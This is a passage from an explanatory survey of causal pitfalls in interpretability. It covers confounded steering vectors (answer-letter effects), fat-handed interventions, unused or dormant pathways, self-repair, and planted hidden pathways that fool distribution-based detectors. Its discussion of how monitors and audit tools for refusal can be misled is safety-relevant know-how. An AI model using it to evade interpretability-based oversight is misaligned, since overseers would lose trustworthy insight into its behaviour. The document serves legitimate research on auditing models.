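Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. Together with the six assignments of labels, this gave 108 conditions for each direction. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, steering followed the original letter, or its counterpart in the new symbols, more than the meaning. In Mistral, for instance, the shift was 2.02 for the letter and 0.35 for the meaning. In Qwen, the shift was larger for the meaning (2.20) than for the letter (1.55). In all four models, an option's position in the list mattered less than its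 letter.

The letter effect comes mostly from a small part of each direction. Gao and colleagues found the subspace in which small changes most affect the model's choice of letter. The part of the direction in this subspace made up 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Steering with the remainder had hardly any effect on the labels either, which suggests that the remainder does not represent the judgement itself. Directions computed before the model had read the answer options also had little effect on letters or labels.

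Other tasks gave mixed results. On MNLI, a natural-language inference dataset of sentence pairs, three models again followed the letter more, while Qwen followed the meaning more. On Social Chemistry 101, where models rate actions as bad, ok or good, steering on average followed the meaning more under all five reassignments. But that experiment used earlier layers in three of the four models, and on NormBank the letter had a larger effect than the meaning only in later layers. Either the layer or the task could therefore explain the difference.

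Multiple-choice results can mislead even when a steering vector is not just favouring one answer letter. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama-2 models. The refusal vector made the models much more likely to choose the refusing option, and swapping the two letters hardly changed this. But it did not make them refuse more in open-ended replies, where the change was −0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, so picking a refusal from a list is apparently a different behaviour from refusing. The sycophancy vector did not increase sycophancy in multiple-choice answers but made open-ended replies 1.11 points more sycophantic.

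A feature can also track a symbol in the prompt instead of what the symbol refers to. One developer fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to take on a personality given by numbers in the system prompt, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Some sparse-autoencoder features correlated at around 0.9 with the neuroticism number, so they appeared to control the model's personality, but steering them had little reliable effect. Steering along a direction computed from anxious and calm prompts did change the model's personality. Of that direction's 32 largest components, 11 were features that distinguish anxious from calm text, and none were the number-tracking features.

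In a further check on 90 replies, the number in the prompt had almost no correlation with the neuroticism the model expressed (−0.015). The features tracked a number that had little effect on the replies. Refusal was different in this case study. Of the 32 largest components of a direction that controlled refusal, 13 were also among the features that detected harmful prompts.

### Interventions that change several things at once

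A vector that carries two concepts is a poor intervention on either of them. Philosophers have spelled out what a good one requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* presents the account that James Woodward published in 2003 as an alternative to Pearl's. To test whether *X* causes *Y*, Woodward requires an intervention that

- causes *X* to take some value,
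- takes full control of *X*, so that its usual causes no longer affect it,
- affects *Y*, if at all, only through *X*, and
- is independent of other causes of *Y* that do not work through *X*.

Steering breaks the rule about full control, because the reading after adding a fixed vector still varies with the prompt. This matters little if the researcher only wants the average effect of a shift. Replacement does take full control of the reading, but if the vector or subspace carries several concepts, either method can affect behaviour through concepts other than the one being tested. A researcher who steers harder on prompts that the model is already likely to refuse would also break the rule about independence.

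Woodward's definition of a direct cause, which the philosopher Eberhardt quotes, also requires all other variables in the set under study to stay fixed while *X* changes. A researcher can easily do this for activations by freezing every other coordinate in the layer, but it is much harder for concepts because nobody has a complete list of them.

An intervention is "fat-handed", rather than surgical, if it changes several relevant variables at once. Better technique can sometimes make an intervention less fat-handed, but not always. For example, nobody can change what a mechanism does as a whole without changing some of its parts, a case Baumgartner and Gebharter discuss in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* notes that, without further restrictions, such interventions leave open which parts belong to the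 mechanism.

If a model's judgement that a request is harmful consists of many activations, an experimenter who wants to change that judgement has to choose which activations to change.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004) show in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* that such a choice can determine the result. In their example, total cholesterol consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

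| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

High HDL occurs in 20% of people and high LDL in 40%, independently of each other. Among people with medium total cholesterol, 61% therefore have heart disease, compared with 48% of the whole population. But setting someone's total to medium gives them a risk of either 10% or 80%, depending on whether the treatment raises HDL or LDL. A randomised trial of one drug would yield one of these figures, and researchers couldn't tell from its data that another drug could yield the other. As *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out, this problem would remain without any confounding, because total cholesterol is the wrong variable to treat as a cause.

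The same change in a probe's reading can also have different effects on behaviour, depending on how the researcher produces it. Suppose a probe adds up two activations, one that makes refusal more likely and one that makes it less likely. Raising the reading by one unit will increase refusals if the researcher changes only the first activation, but reduce them if the researcher changes only the second. Steering along the probe's direction, which raises both equally, is only one of many ways to produce the new reading. This may be one reason why probes that are good for detection often work poorly for steering.

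Spirtes and Scheines also consider a version of the example in which the risk depends only on the total. Every way of setting the total then has the same effect on heart disease, and they call the effect determinate. A researcher can check whether an effect is determinate in a language model by producing the same reading in several ways, for instance with replacement values from different kinds of source prompt, and comparing the refusal rates. If the rates agree, it makes sense to say the reading controls refusal. If they differ, the claim should specify which manipulation was used. Agreement on refusal would not guarantee agreement on other behaviour, because an effect can be determinate for one outcome and ambiguous for another.

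### Activations outside the normal range

A strong intervention may also stop the network from working normally. Grant and colleagues report that some patching experiments multiply features by as much as 15. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian steered models that were writing summaries and found that high steering strengths consistently caused repetition and false statements.

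This kind of damage is at least visible. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an intervention appears to succeed but works in an abnormal way. One layer's activations (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄) are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The next layer has three units, and the network answers "A" if any of them is active. One of these units is active only if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄ is positive, which never happens with the four natural activation vectors.

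The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B activations (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now gives the intended answer, "A", but only because the normally silent unit has a value of 0.5. With the other class B input, the same vector also produces "A", but by activating a unit that class A normally uses. The researcher could not tell from the answers that the network had reached them differently.

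Grant and colleagues suggest moving the steered activations to the nearest point between natural ones. In their example, this turns off the abnormal unit and the answer is no longer "A", which they take as confirmation that the original effect was abnormal. But in this example the correction also removes the effect that worked through a normal unit. For both class B inputs, the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two class A inputs, and no unit is active there. Moving activations to a point between natural ones also doesn't guarantee that the result is natural.

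Grant and colleagues also tested a remedy for distributed alignment search (DAS). The experimenter averages natural activations that have the combination of concept values the intervention is meant to produce. The search is then penalised when the intervened activations are far from that average. In the Alpaca price experiment, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a simulation, subspaces found with the penalty alone also transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller deviations reduce the risk of abnormal processing but do not eliminate it.

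Adding a vector also moves the activations along every feature direction that is not perpendicular to it. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses the new activations to keep these changes small, taking into account how activations normally vary. It harms performance on unrelated tasks less than simply adding the vector does. But it cannot correct a confounded vector, because it takes the target direction as given. If that direction is *f* + *m*, the method still steers along *f* + *m*, with smaller changes to other features.

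### Crossed designs and matched pairs

The most direct remedy for confounded prompts is to vary the factors independently. With equal numbers of formal emails, informal emails, formal text messages and informal text messages, the effect of the medium cancels out, and the difference in means between formal and informal prompts is *f* if the two factors have additive effects.

Gao and colleagues averaged the directions from all six assignments of labels to answer letters. Across the 108 conditions, the average advantage of letter over meaning fell from 0.58 to −0.96, so meaning had the larger effect. Mistral was the only model in which letters still had a slightly larger effect. The gain with the original letters shrank from 4.62 to 1.26, which suggests that most of it had come from the letters. When the models answered with the labels themselves, the gain rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

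The balanced direction may still not represent a judgement about norms. Steering with it slightly reduced the share of pairs that the models ranked correctly, by 0.25 to 0.73 percentage points compared with random vectors, depending on the answer format. If the direction represented such a judgement, steering might have helped the models distinguish the chef from the engineer, although this is a demanding test because the same vector goes into both situations and cannot respond to the difference between them. The direction seems to push every answer towards "expected" whatever the situation. A direction computed from prompts that only named a label, without any situation, also had a strong effect when models answered with the labels, so the balanced direction could owe much of its effect to the word "expected".

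*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a related design to separate correctness from the answer a model already tends to favour. It computes steering vectors from questions where the favoured answer is correct, then tests them both on such questions and on questions where the favoured answer is wrong.

Crossing factors works only for those the researcher has thought of, and ten two-valued factors already need 1,024 combinations. Some combinations may not exist, just as the CANDLE images include no large objects in the hall.

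Matched pairs are more practical when there are many factors, because both prompts in a pair share most of their content. For this reason, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) recommends contrasting alternatives for the same input where the data provide them. But the NormBank pairs were already closely matched, and the directions still followed the answer letters. Prompts with matched situations can still have different answers, and the activations just before an answer reflect what the model is about to say. To find the model's judgement, a researcher also has to vary the answer independently of the judgement.

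Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under the method's assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. To separate formality from medium, for example, the training data still need some pairs in which formality changes and the medium does not.

A model can also write the pairs. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) strengthens a sparse-autoencoder feature while a model writes, producing texts that should differ mainly in that feature. Such texts could help researchers study how readers react, but they would be a circular test of the feature's meaning, because they differ in whatever the feature actually controls.

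### Adjustment by double machine learning

Researchers who cannot balance the prompts can adjust statistically instead. *One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes a procedure for estimating how a concept in a text, such as a respectful tone, affects an outcome, such as a reader's response.

Sood starts with pairs of texts that differ as little as possible apart from the concept, takes the differences between their activations, and finds the few directions that explain most of the variation. These directions should be stable across different halves of the data, agree with ratings of the concept, and not correlate strongly with nuisances such as length or sentiment. If the checks fail, Sood concludes that this model has no clean subspace for the concept. Allowing for that conclusion is valuable because a difference in means always produces a vector, whether or not the model represents the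 concept along a single direction.

If the checks succeed, Sood splits each text's activations into a concept reading *Z* and a remainder *R*, and assumes that

*Y* = θ*Z* + *g*(*R*, *X*) + noise,

where *Y* is the outcome, *X* stands for other known characteristics, and *g* can be any function. Double machine learning then estimates θ in three steps:

1. Train one model to predict *Y* from *R* and *X*, and another to predict *Z* from *R* and *X*.
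2. On data that these models have not seen, subtract the predictions from the actual values of *Y* and *Z*.
3. Regress what is left of *Y* on what is left of *Z*. The slope is the estimate of θ.

This works only if enough of the variation in *Z* remains after accounting for the controls. In the formality example, where 90% of formal prompts and 10% of informal ones ask for an email, 36% of the variation in formality remains after accounting for the medium. With 99% and 1%, only 4% remains, and if all formal prompts and no informal ones ask for an email, none does. Using *R* as a control may leave even less. Although *R* is perpendicular to the concept directions, it isn't necessarily statistically independent of *Z*, and a statistical model could often predict *Z* very well from the thousands of activations in *R*.

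Adjusting for too much is also a risk. If a respectful tone makes a text longer, and longer texts persuade more readers, part of the effect of tone goes through length. Controlling for the length information in *R* would remove that part. Sood discusses this problem and claims only that θ is a local effect of the learned reading in one particular model, not the effect of respect in general.

Double machine learning adds little when the outcome is inside a language model, because the researcher can change *Z*, hold *R* fixed and run the rest of the network. This gives the effect of the reading without statistical adjustment. Whether the reading represents respect still depends on the prompt pairs.

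### Front-door identification

Pearl's front-door criterion can sometimes recover a causal effect even if *X* and *Y* have a common cause that nobody has measured. It uses a mediator *M* that meets three conditions:

- *M* lies on every causal path from *X* to *Y*.
- *X* and *M* are not confounded.
- All back-door paths from *M* to *Y* pass through *X*, so holding *X* fixed blocks them.

The effect of *X* is then

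*P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σₘ *P*(*m* | *x*) Σₓ′ *P*(*y* | *m*, *x*′) *P*(*x*′).

The inner sum gives the effect of the mediator on the outcome, adjusted for *X*, and the outer sum weights it by how *X* affects the mediator.

Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026) apply this idea to steering in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*. Their causal graph runs from the prompt to the activations at one layer and then to the output. They require that no hidden cause affects both the activations and the output, that the prompt blocks all back-door paths between them, and that every relevant activation value has a positive probability given the prompt.

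The front-door criterion has nothing to correct here because the graph contains no hidden common cause of prompt and output, although the full residual stream, at all token positions, does lie on every path between them. The formula that Doan and colleagues derive also reduces to the probability of the output given the steered activations, because its sum runs over natural activation values that appear only in a set of probabilities adding up to one. A researcher can get that probability by running the steered model.

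The requirement of positive probability also fails. A given prompt produces exactly one set of activations at a layer, so any steered value has zero probability. Observation alone therefore could not identify the effect, but this does not matter to someone who can set the activations directly.

Front-door identification would be more useful for a claim about a concept. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the effect of a request's harmfulness on refusal, but the harmful and harmless requests come from different websites with different writing styles. The website is then a common cause of harmfulness and style, and style may affect refusal. The full residual stream cannot serve as the mediator because it also encodes style, so the website confounds the relationship between harmfulness and the residual stream. A subspace that responds only to harmfulness would avoid this problem, but it would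 also have to carry the *whole* effect of harmfulness on refusal. The researcher would therefore need to establish both properties before using the front-door formula, and these are the main things the intervention experiments are meant to test.

In the hypothetical model from the first section, incomplete mediation makes the front-door formula underestimate the effect of harmfulness on refusal. The model refuses 2% of harmless requests, or 60% if the mediator has its harmful value, and 98% of harmful requests, or 10% if the mediator has its harmless value. If half of all requests are harmful, the formula averages 60% and 98% to get 79% for the mediator's harmful value, and 2% and 10% to get 6% for its harmless value. It therefore estimates the effect at 73 percentage points, while the true effect is 96.

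Doan and colleagues' method learns a steering vector together with a mask that selects some of the activations at a layer. For power-seeking, wealth-seeking and hallucination, steering only 10% to 30% of the activations achieved 97% to 100% of the effect of steering all of them. The wealth-seeking scores were 3.96 with partial steering and 3.98 with full steering. Much of an ordinary steering vector therefore seems unnecessary, and leaving that part out may reduce side effects.

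This does not show that the selected activations account for the whole behaviour without steering. Doan and colleagues assume that a small set of activations fully mediates each behaviour, and their theoretical guarantee applies only if the mask selects that set. A researcher could test the assumption by running the model on prompts that normally elicit wealth-seeking while holding the selected activations at their values from neutral prompts. If the wealth-seeking continued, other activations must also contribute to it.

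## Interventions that work through unused pathways

In an interchange intervention, replacing a variable's value can change the behaviour exactly as predicted even if the model never uses that variable on ordinary prompts. This can happen even when the prompts are free of confounding and the variable tracks the right concept, because the part of the variable that tracks the concept may not be the part that affects the behaviour.

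### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a variable can arise from two directions that do nothing on their own:

- A causally disconnected direction has no effect on the output, whatever value it takes, but its value may differ between prompts.
- A dormant direction has nearly the same value on all the prompts in the study, but giving it an unusual value would change the output.

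Suppose the disconnected direction has a high value on harmful requests and a low value on harmless ones. Replacing its value on one request with its value on the other doesn't change the output, because later layers don't use it. Doing the same for the dormant direction also changes nothing, because its value is the same on both requests. But the value along the sum of the two directions differs between the requests, because of the disconnected direction. Replacing that value shifts the activations along both directions, so the dormant direction takes a value it never has in ordinary runs, and the output changes.

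This sum passes the tests for both links described in the first section, because it responds to harm and replacing its value makes the model refuse. Yet it plays no part in the model's ordinary refusals.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number. The network takes an input *x*, computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃ = *x*. *h*₁ is disconnected, *h*₂ is dormant and *h*₃ carries the number. The combined direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The table shows the results for a base input of 3 and a source input of 5.

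| What the experimenter replaces | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| *h*₁ | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
| *h*₂ | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| *h*₃ | (3, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The combined direction | (4, 1, 3) | 5 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ in full | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |

The reading along the combined direction is 3/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source. Raising the base reading by 2/√2 adds 1 to both *h*₁ and *h*₂. The output doesn't depend on *h*₁, but the change to *h*₂ adds 2 to it, which is the same result as replacing *h*₃.

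In the last row, replacing more of the hidden layer has less effect because a second direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, has the opposite effect to the first. Replacing the value along it gives (4, −1, 3) and an output of 1. Replacing *h*₁ and *h*₂ in full changes the values along both directions, and their effects of +2 and −2 cancel.

### A direction in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, using a task where the model completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the right way to complete "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to" is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, use that signal to copy the other name.

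The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads. An MLP processes each token separately and adds its result to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP, which made it a good place to look for a false positive. A matrix reduces its 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space are disconnected from the MLP's output.

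The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction in this MLP layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then replaced the value along each direction with its value from a prompt that differed only in the order of the two names, which should make the model choose the wrong name. They measured the fall in the logit difference, which is the log odds of the right name against the wrong one. A fall of more than 100% means the model usually prefers the wrong name.

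| What the experimenter replaces | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

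The first three rows resemble the toy network. Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, while replacing a single direction within it made the model considerably less confident. On a prompt with the average logit difference of 3.5, a 46.7% fall in that difference would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6:1. Most of this effect disappeared without the disconnected part, which by definition cannot influence the output.

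The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' choice between the names is most sensitive. The comparison is not quite exact, because every direction in the residual stream is read by some later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore counted a direction as disconnected if the three main name movers do not read it.

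Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names and templates. There was also a direction with an even stronger effect after the MLP layer's weights were replaced with random matrices. Such a direction can exist whatever the layer has learned, so finding one reveals little about what the layer does.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts, where replacing the activation along one MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that editing a fact by slightly changing an MLP layer's weights is nearly equivalent to such an intervention. This would explain an earlier finding that these edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

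### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion".

Wu and colleagues argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it also rejects directions that everyone considers genuine. In the toy network, only the part of a direction that lies along the output weights, (0, 2, 1), affects the output. For *h*₃, this part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, replacing *h*₃ gives an output of 5, but they calculate that replacing only this part gives 1.8, so the output changes by only a fifth as much.

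This result depends on the length of the vector. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length less than one, so using it without rescaling makes only part of the replacement. If it is rescaled to length one, as replacement along a direction requires, the output is 5 and *h*₃ keeps its whole effect. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss. The combined direction also keeps its whole effect, because in a network with a single output every direction that affects the output has the same useful part. The toy network is therefore a poor guide to whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP layer writes to 768 dimensions.

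Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that does not depend on this calculation. Natural activations vary along disconnected directions as well as connected ones, and nothing in training prevents this. A distributed representation that the model uses will therefore usually have a disconnected part, and finding one is no reason for suspicion. They regard the MLP directions as facts about the network's geometry that interpretability methods should be able to discover.

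They also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would interpret as a failure to find anything. In their own study of prices in Alpaca, interchange intervention accuracy is often around 85%. The logit difference can also exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

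The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Many directions could pass that test, because it only requires making the model return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

Makelov and colleagues had themselves conceded an important point about the toy network. They admit that the distinction between true and illusory directions is artificial there, because one can rotate the hidden layer and describe the same network with these axes:

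- (1, 1, 0)/√2, the combined direction, now carries the number.
- (−1, 1, −2)/√6 is disconnected, because its product with the output weights is zero.
- (−1, 1, 1)/√3 is dormant, because its product with (*x*, 0, *x*) is always zero.

On these axes, *h*₃ is a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions, so the true and illusory directions have swapped roles. Wu and colleagues argue similarly, comparing the network to the formula *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies *x* in two different ways.

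Makelov and colleagues reply that the same rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream. They think the boundaries between components should matter, because attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer on such a path contains two strong signals that cancel exactly. However, they acknowledge that they have no definition of a network's true explanation, and that researchers have seen some cancellation between whole components.

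The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also reached an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP layer, and concluded that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the names' positions. The groups still disagree about whether an explanation must respect the boundaries between components, and about how often a search for a variable finds a pathway that the model does not use.

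The first question matters less for a safety claim than it may seem. An auditor who monitors a variable to predict refusals needs one whose natural variation affects refusal. Replacing the entire MLP activation tests this for the whole layer, and doing so in GPT-2 had almost no effect.

### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

It is hard to measure how often searches find unused pathways, because nobody knows which pathways a real model uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' behaviour. After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and check whether the intervention still worked.

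Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with hidden pathways that pushed neurons outside their normal range. On one task, choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS seems to use whichever pathway is easiest, so a high interchange intervention accuracy is weak evidence if an easy hidden pathway exists.

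These interventions were all in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching because every signal at a token has to pass through it. The advice is still sensible because the signal cannot bypass an intervention there, but the intervention could work through a dormant pathway later in the model.

Checking how far an intervention moves the activations from their natural values does not help much either. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that used a planted pathway (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46), because these successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. The toy network has the same property. Its natural states all have the form (*x*, 0, *x*). The combined direction produces the state (4, 1, 3), which is 1.22 away from the nearest natural state, while replacing *h*₃ produces (3,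 0, 5), which is 1.41 away.

This is a problem for tools that rely on distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, labels a replacement "pernicious" if it is far from normal activations and has a noticeable effect. It measures how far with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how activations normally vary. In Liu and Chen's tests, the AUROC of this distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

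Liu and Chen's own test limits each MLP neuron downstream of the intervention to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The test's AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed neurons outside their normal range. In the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unusual.

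In unmodified models, this test found that at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most important natural directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of that version's 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task looked suspicious.

These results suggest that the error is uncommon in practice, as Wu and colleagues would expect, but they cover only simple grammatical tasks. With planted pathways, the test caught 80% to 94% of the false successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that did not.

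### Used variables that look idle

Interventions can also produce the opposite error, making a variable that the model uses appear to do nothing. This can happen when later components compensate for the change.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the predicted token. The ablation effect is how much the score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also disrupts later layers that depend on the ablated one.

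In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Later MLP layers that had been lowering the predicted token's score also lowered it less. This surprised the researchers because the model had been trained without dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would encourage such redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

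self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An experimenter who looked only at the ablation would underestimate the head's contribution by more than half.

Self-repair occurred in many late heads across several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution. Rushing and Nanda identify two sources of self-repair.

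The first cause of self-repair is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its scores. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, even if no other component compensates for the missing output. Suppose the right token has a score of 10, and removing a head that contributes 0.5 increases the scaling factor by 2%. The score becomes 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that LayerNorm accounts for 30% of self-repair.

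The second source is erasure. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of the erasure, but they differ from prompt to prompt.

### Backups or counterweights

In the task with Mary and John, ablating the name movers causes other heads, known as backup name movers, to copy the name instead. Rushing and Nanda note that these heads also copy names in ordinary text, so they are not simply spares that switch on when something breaks, although the name "self-repair" suggests this.

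Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works like erasure and is already active before the ablation. They tested this by changing a signal gradually instead of deleting it. Four chat models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and those for a matching false one, and measured the contribution of later neurons and directions at each step. They describe this contribution as

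*E*(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 when the main neurons have their normal value, 0 halfway between the two statements, and −1 when they have the other statement's value. The last case is an ordinary interchange intervention. If γ is negative, the later direction is a counterweight, which pushes harder against the answer as the main signal grows stronger.

The contributions changed steadily with λ, whereas a backup that switches on after damage would produce a flat line followed by a sudden rise. Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two intermediate values fairly well, with *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's contribution to the right answer went from −2.1 in normal runs to +3.9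 when the researchers pushed the main neurons well past their values for the opposite statement.

This is good evidence that many components that seem to repair the damage were already counterweights before it occurred. But the evidence comes from a single task with one-word answers, and the researchers chose directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for attention heads.

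The distinction affects how to interpret a weak ablation result. With a counterweight, the ablation measures the component's net influence but understates what the component does. With true redundancy, even the net influence can be misleading. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two variables is high, and harmful requests raise both. Setting just one to the value it takes on harmless requests leaves the refusal rate at 100%, so each looks irrelevant, although changing both would stop all refusals. Either a counterweight or redundancy would fit Frank's finding that ten heads together affected refusal in Phi-4-mini far more than the best single head did.

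### Checks for both errors

The following checks can reveal an intervention that works through an unused pathway.

| Check | Warning sign | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole component | The component has no effect, but a direction inside it does | Two genuine signals may cancel |
| Remove the direction's disconnected part and rescale the rest | Most of the effect disappears | Genuine directions can have a disconnected part too |
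| Repeat the search with random weights in that component | The search still finds a direction that works | Applies to the component, not to one particular direction |
| Limit later neurons to their natural ranges | The effect disappears | Misses unusual combinations of normal values |
| Test on new prompts and in other contexts | The effect changes or disappears | Nobody can test every context |

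The last check matters because an intervention may have a side effect that appears only later. Grant and colleagues added a signal from the context to their small network. After the intervention, the network gives the intended answer while this signal is weak but switches to a third answer once the signal exceeds 0.75. Without the intervention, even a signal of 1 would not produce that third answer.

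Researchers can also try to prevent the error during the search. Liu and Chen penalised DAS for producing unusual activity in later layers of GPT-2. For planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, the penalty reduced the share of successes on the pronoun task that depended mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred the search from the genuine directions, the penalty reduced false successes but did not eliminate them. The success rate fell from 34.5–66% to 17–41%, depending on the kind of pathway, and at least 92% of the remaining successes depended mainly on the planted pathways.

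Other checks can reveal a variable that only looks idle.

| Check | Warning sign | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Write the variable's active value into prompts that lack it | The behaviour appears, although removing the value had little effect | May work through an unused pathway |
| Compare the direct effect with the ablation effect | The direct effect is much larger | Misses variables that act only through later components |
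| Change several candidates together | The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones | The number of combinations grows quickly |
| Change the value in small steps | Later components shift steadily in the opposite direction | Requires a measure of each component's contribution |
| Hold later components and LayerNorm at their normal values | The effect becomes larger | Also blocks genuine indirect effects |

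Rushing and Nanda also advise against setting activations to zero, which can change the length of the residual stream considerably. Ahmad and colleagues add that zeroing corresponds to a different value of λ for each prompt, so averaging over prompts mixes interventions of very different strengths.

The two sets of checks can interfere with each other. Limiting later neurons to their natural ranges may trigger compensation elsewhere, as Liu and Chen acknowledge, which can make a genuine effect look suspicious. Writing an active value into a prompt that lacks it is one of the best ways to find a redundant variable, but it can also activate a dormant pathway. If a variable passes only that test, the experimenter should check the later layers before concluding that the model uses it.

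## When many internal variables fit the evidence equally well

More than one internal variable can pass all of these checks. Researchers studying disentangled representations met this problem early because they wanted to learn features from unlabelled images. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unlabelled images alone cannot determine the factors behind them.

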